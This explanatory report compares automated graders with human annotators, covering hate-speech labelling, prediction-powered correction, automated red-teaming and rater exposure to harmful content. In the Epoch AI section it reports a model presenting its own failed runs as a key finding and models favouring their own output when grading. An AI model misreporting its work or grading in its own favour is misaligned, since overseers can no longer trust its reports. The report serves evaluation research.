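The scores are almost equal because the second classifier's extra false alarms offset the anti-immigrant comments it caught. But on a platform, GPT-5.2's labels would lead moderators to wrongly remove nearly twice as many comments and leave up far fewer anti-immigrant ones. Which classifier is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a single score doesn't measure.

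Many of the false alarms involved criticism of policy. The team read 18 comments about border control on which GPT-5.2 and the annotators disagreed, and all 18 were aimed at politicians or their decisions. One was "Who opened the borders?" The annotators had left such comments unflagged because the comments did not portray immigrants negatively.

GPT-5.2 may simply have been following its instructions. The team's single-question prompt defined anti-immigrant comments to include opposition to "immigration policies" and calls for stricter borders. The model's flagging rate for comments on welfare and economic competition was also within the human range. It flagged 62% of them, while one of the six annotators flagged 65% and the other five flagged between 18% and 33%.

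When GPT-5.2 answered the two questions instead, most of the excess disappeared. It flagged 34% of the welfare comments, while the annotators flagged 33%. Classifiers trained on its labels made about two false alarms for every miss, much like those trained on human labels.

Border control remained the exception. GPT-5.2 still flagged 82% of those comments, while the annotators flagged only 33%. The guidelines for the second question also list demands for stricter borders as a sign of negative portrayal, so the annotators seem to have read them less literally than the model did. Only about 11 test comments were about border control, and leaving them out changed macro F1 by at most 0.004, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall score would miss this disagreement.

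An independent expert later relabelled 120 test comments without seeing the earlier labels. The expert agreed with the annotators' majority on 88.3% of them and with Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert did not. For some of these, the expert noted that the writer took a restrictive position without clearly demeaning anyone. This supports the annotators' reading, though it is one person's judgment.

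### Checking an automated grader against people

An automated grader of model outputs can have the same kind of bias. To check for it, evaluators draw a random sample of outputs, have people label them without seeing the grader's labels, and compare the two sets of labels. They need to count false alarms and misses separately, because a grader with high overall agreement can still make most of its mistakes in one direction.

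The same sample can also correct the grader's overall result. The method, called prediction-powered inference, subtracts the grader's average error in the sample from its result on the full set:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the full set − (false positives − false negatives) / sample size

A false positive here is an output that meets the criterion according to the grader but not according to people. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of 10,000 answers. People label a separate random sample of 400. In that sample, the grader accepts 28 answers that people reject and rejects 8 that people accept:

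corrected rate = 60% − (28 − 8) / 400 = 60% − 5% = 55%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the grader is. In this example, the paper's variance formula gives a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. With the 400 human labels alone, the margin would be 4.9 points, and the evaluator would need about 1,020 human labels to match the combined method.

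The saving is much smaller when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests. Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 answers as unsafe and, in a human-labelled sample of 400, wrongly flags 20 and misses 8. The corrected rate is 9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of 2.8 points. The automated run barely narrows the margin because the grader's mistakes are nearly as common as unsafe answers.

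The correction can still change a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves a chatbot's answers. The automated grader gives longer answers higher scores, and plain writing makes answers shorter, so the feature seems to have no effect. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. Correcting the grader's scores with these labels shows that the feature helps.

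The method works only if the sample is random and the human labels are good. The TikTok sample evidently wasn't random, because GPT-5.2 flagged 28.1% of the 5,000 comments that people had labelled but only 21.8% of the whole set. Applying the correction anyway gives two estimates of the same anti-immigrant rate, 16.5% with the two-question labels and 13.0% with the single-question labels, and the gap is too large to be chance.

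Poor human labels cause a different problem. If the raters share a blind spot, the correction moves the grader's result towards their mistake.

### Where automated graders match people and where they fail

Automated graders do best when a written policy settles the question. When three in-house safety experts checked the grader in SAGE, Jindal and colleagues' automated testing system, kappa was above 0.8 for every grading prompt. HealthBench's grader did about as well as individual physicians, but GDPval's grader, which judged longer work, did worse than the experts.

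Subtle harm is harder to detect, at least for specialised filters. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, had language models write trolling comments for real Reddit discussions. Five people judged 100 comments, half of them harmless, and were right 88.8% of the time on average. Four widely used filters caught only 13.5% of the trolling on average, although they caught 91% of the hate speech in an older dataset from the social network Gab.

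Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 96.8% of the trolling harmful, so not all automated graders share the filters' weakness. The definition of harm matters too. One of the trolling examples Lee and colleagues gave their models called a video game "vaporware", which most platforms would allow.

The labels on 38 comments about Islam show how a human standard can go wrong. The TikTok annotators flagged 66% of the comments and GPT-5.2 flagged 63% with the two questions, but they agreed on only half of them, about what chance would produce. With the single question, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators more often, and in ten of the 12 disagreements it flagged a comment that they had not. One of the disputed comments was "Muslim-free please". Under the two-question rule, hostility to a religion does not count unless the comment also refers to immigrants. The rule may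 suit a study of attitudes to immigration, but a hate-speech evaluation that used these labels as its standard would penalise a grader for flagging obvious hatred.

A majority label can also hide a minority's view. Five of the six annotators identified as white and one as Asian, and the paper does not give their religion. If one Muslim annotator had objected to a comment that the other five passed, the majority label would not have shown the objection. A grader that matches the majority perfectly would repeat that omission thousands of times. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting agreement separately for each group of annotators, if they have enough annotators from each group.

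Graders also miss faults that take skill to find. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image by GPT-5.5. To catch it, a grader would have to open the project and inspect the geometry, which a model can't do if it can't operate the software reliably. The models whose work of this kind most needs careful checking may therefore have no automated grader that can check it.

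Epoch AI's hand-graded tests avoid this problem. In October's round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran an experiment with such a tight limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader that checked only for a clear finding backed by data could easily have passed the report.

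In the November round, Hong found that two Claude models had reached a contractor's standard, though not an employee's, at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a serious weakness in a grader, and more capable models may not fix it. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and could be more biased.

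A sample of human labels can reveal this bias, but evaluators need a separate sample for each model they compare. Suppose a grader adds five points to the score of a model from its own family and nothing to a rival's. If evaluators pool both models' outputs, the average error is 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 from both scores leaves the five-point advantage unchanged.

### Automated red-teaming

Automation can also spare people the work of provoking a model into harmful replies. In SAGE, people supply only a description of the application and a policy that defines harm. One language model then plays users with different personalities, and another grades the conversations. Jindal and colleagues ran 6,300 conversations of up to seven turns this way, far more than a small team could manage by hand. Harmful replies became more common as conversations grew longer, a pattern that single-prompt tests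 cannot detect.

People still had to read some of the results. Three experts checked SAGE's grader, and five people judged the sample of trolling comments. But they read only a small share of the total, and none of them had to write abuse.

How much automation helps depends on what makes red-teaming distressing. If the harm comes from playing the abuser, as Pendse and colleagues argue, automation removes most of it. But the Korean testers seem to have suffered more from the chatbot's remarks about their group, and people who check an automated grader have to read similar remarks.

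Automated testers also have weaknesses. Several models that Jindal and colleagues tried in the role of the user repeated themselves, lost track of the conversation or refused to take part. Lee and colleagues point out that models often write stereotyped, simplistic abuse. Developers therefore still need people to come up with new prompts. Automation can then produce variations of them, as OpenAI did with its red-teamers' prompts for DALL-E 3.

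### Does automation protect the people who remain?

Automation reduces the total amount of harmful material that people read. In the main round of the TikTok study, each annotator received three hours' pay for about 1,100 judgments, or roughly ten seconds per judgment. At that pace, one person would need about 70 hours to label all 25,974 comments.

The reduction is smaller for evaluation because several people usually read each test item. If GPT-5.2 had supplied all the training labels, people would still have had to make 4,350 (53%) of the study's 8,150 human judgments.

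A common worry is that machines will handle the routine items and leave people with the worst, so that each hour of work contains more harmful material. The TikTok study gives some idea of how large this effect is. GPT-5.2 counted 5,651 anti-immigrant comments, which is 22% of the comments about immigration but only about 2% of the 277,902 from which Llama selected them, assuming Llama missed few. Llama's filter therefore made hostile comments about 11 times as common in what the annotators read. It also saved a lot of reading, since finding 1,000 hostile comments without the filter would have meant reading about 50,000.

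Sending people only the contested cases would have had a milder effect. In the pilot, six annotators labelled 200 comments, and the majority considered 22% of them anti-immigrant. Among the roughly 89 comments that the six disagreed on, the share was about 35%.

The hardest comments to classify are not necessarily the worst to read. "When are the border controls coming?" divided people and models, but it would upset hardly anyone. Plainly vicious comments are easier for a machine to recognise. In other work, difficult material is more often disturbing too, as in the chatbot's list of warning signs for an eating disorder.

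The effect on a rater also depends on what happens to the hours saved. In this invented example, a grader handles the clear cases and passes on 100 outputs that take twice as long to judge:

| | People read everything | People read uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 50 | 40 |
| Time per output | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Total hours | 16.7 | 3.3 |
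| Harmful outputs per hour | 3 | 12 |

Raters read a fifth fewer harmful outputs in total, but four times as many per hour. If the employer gives them harmless work for the rest of the week, they are better off. If it fills their shifts with uncertain cases from other projects, they see 96 harmful outputs in an eight-hour day instead of 24. If it cuts their hours, they lose most of their pay.

Hakimi and colleagues did not measure exposure per hour. Surveys by Gauthier, Spence and their colleagues recorded how long or how often moderators saw distressing material, so they do not show whether automation has made those hours worse. A vendor could find out by counting, in its own records, the harmful items each person read per hour before and after it introduced an automated grader. Until someone publishes such figures, a daily limit on harmful items would protect raters more reliably than a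 limit on hours.

Evaluators can also reduce the concentration of harmful content by having people check a random sample. At a 5% failure rate, a rater who checks 400 random outputs reads about 20 harmful ones, spread among 380 others. Random checks also catch errors that classifiers make with high confidence, which people would miss if they saw only the uncertain cases. Among the errors of classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels, 11–30% had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. But a random sample contains few examples of rare failures, so an evaluator who needs many examples of dangerous output will still have to ask someone to read a concentrated batch.
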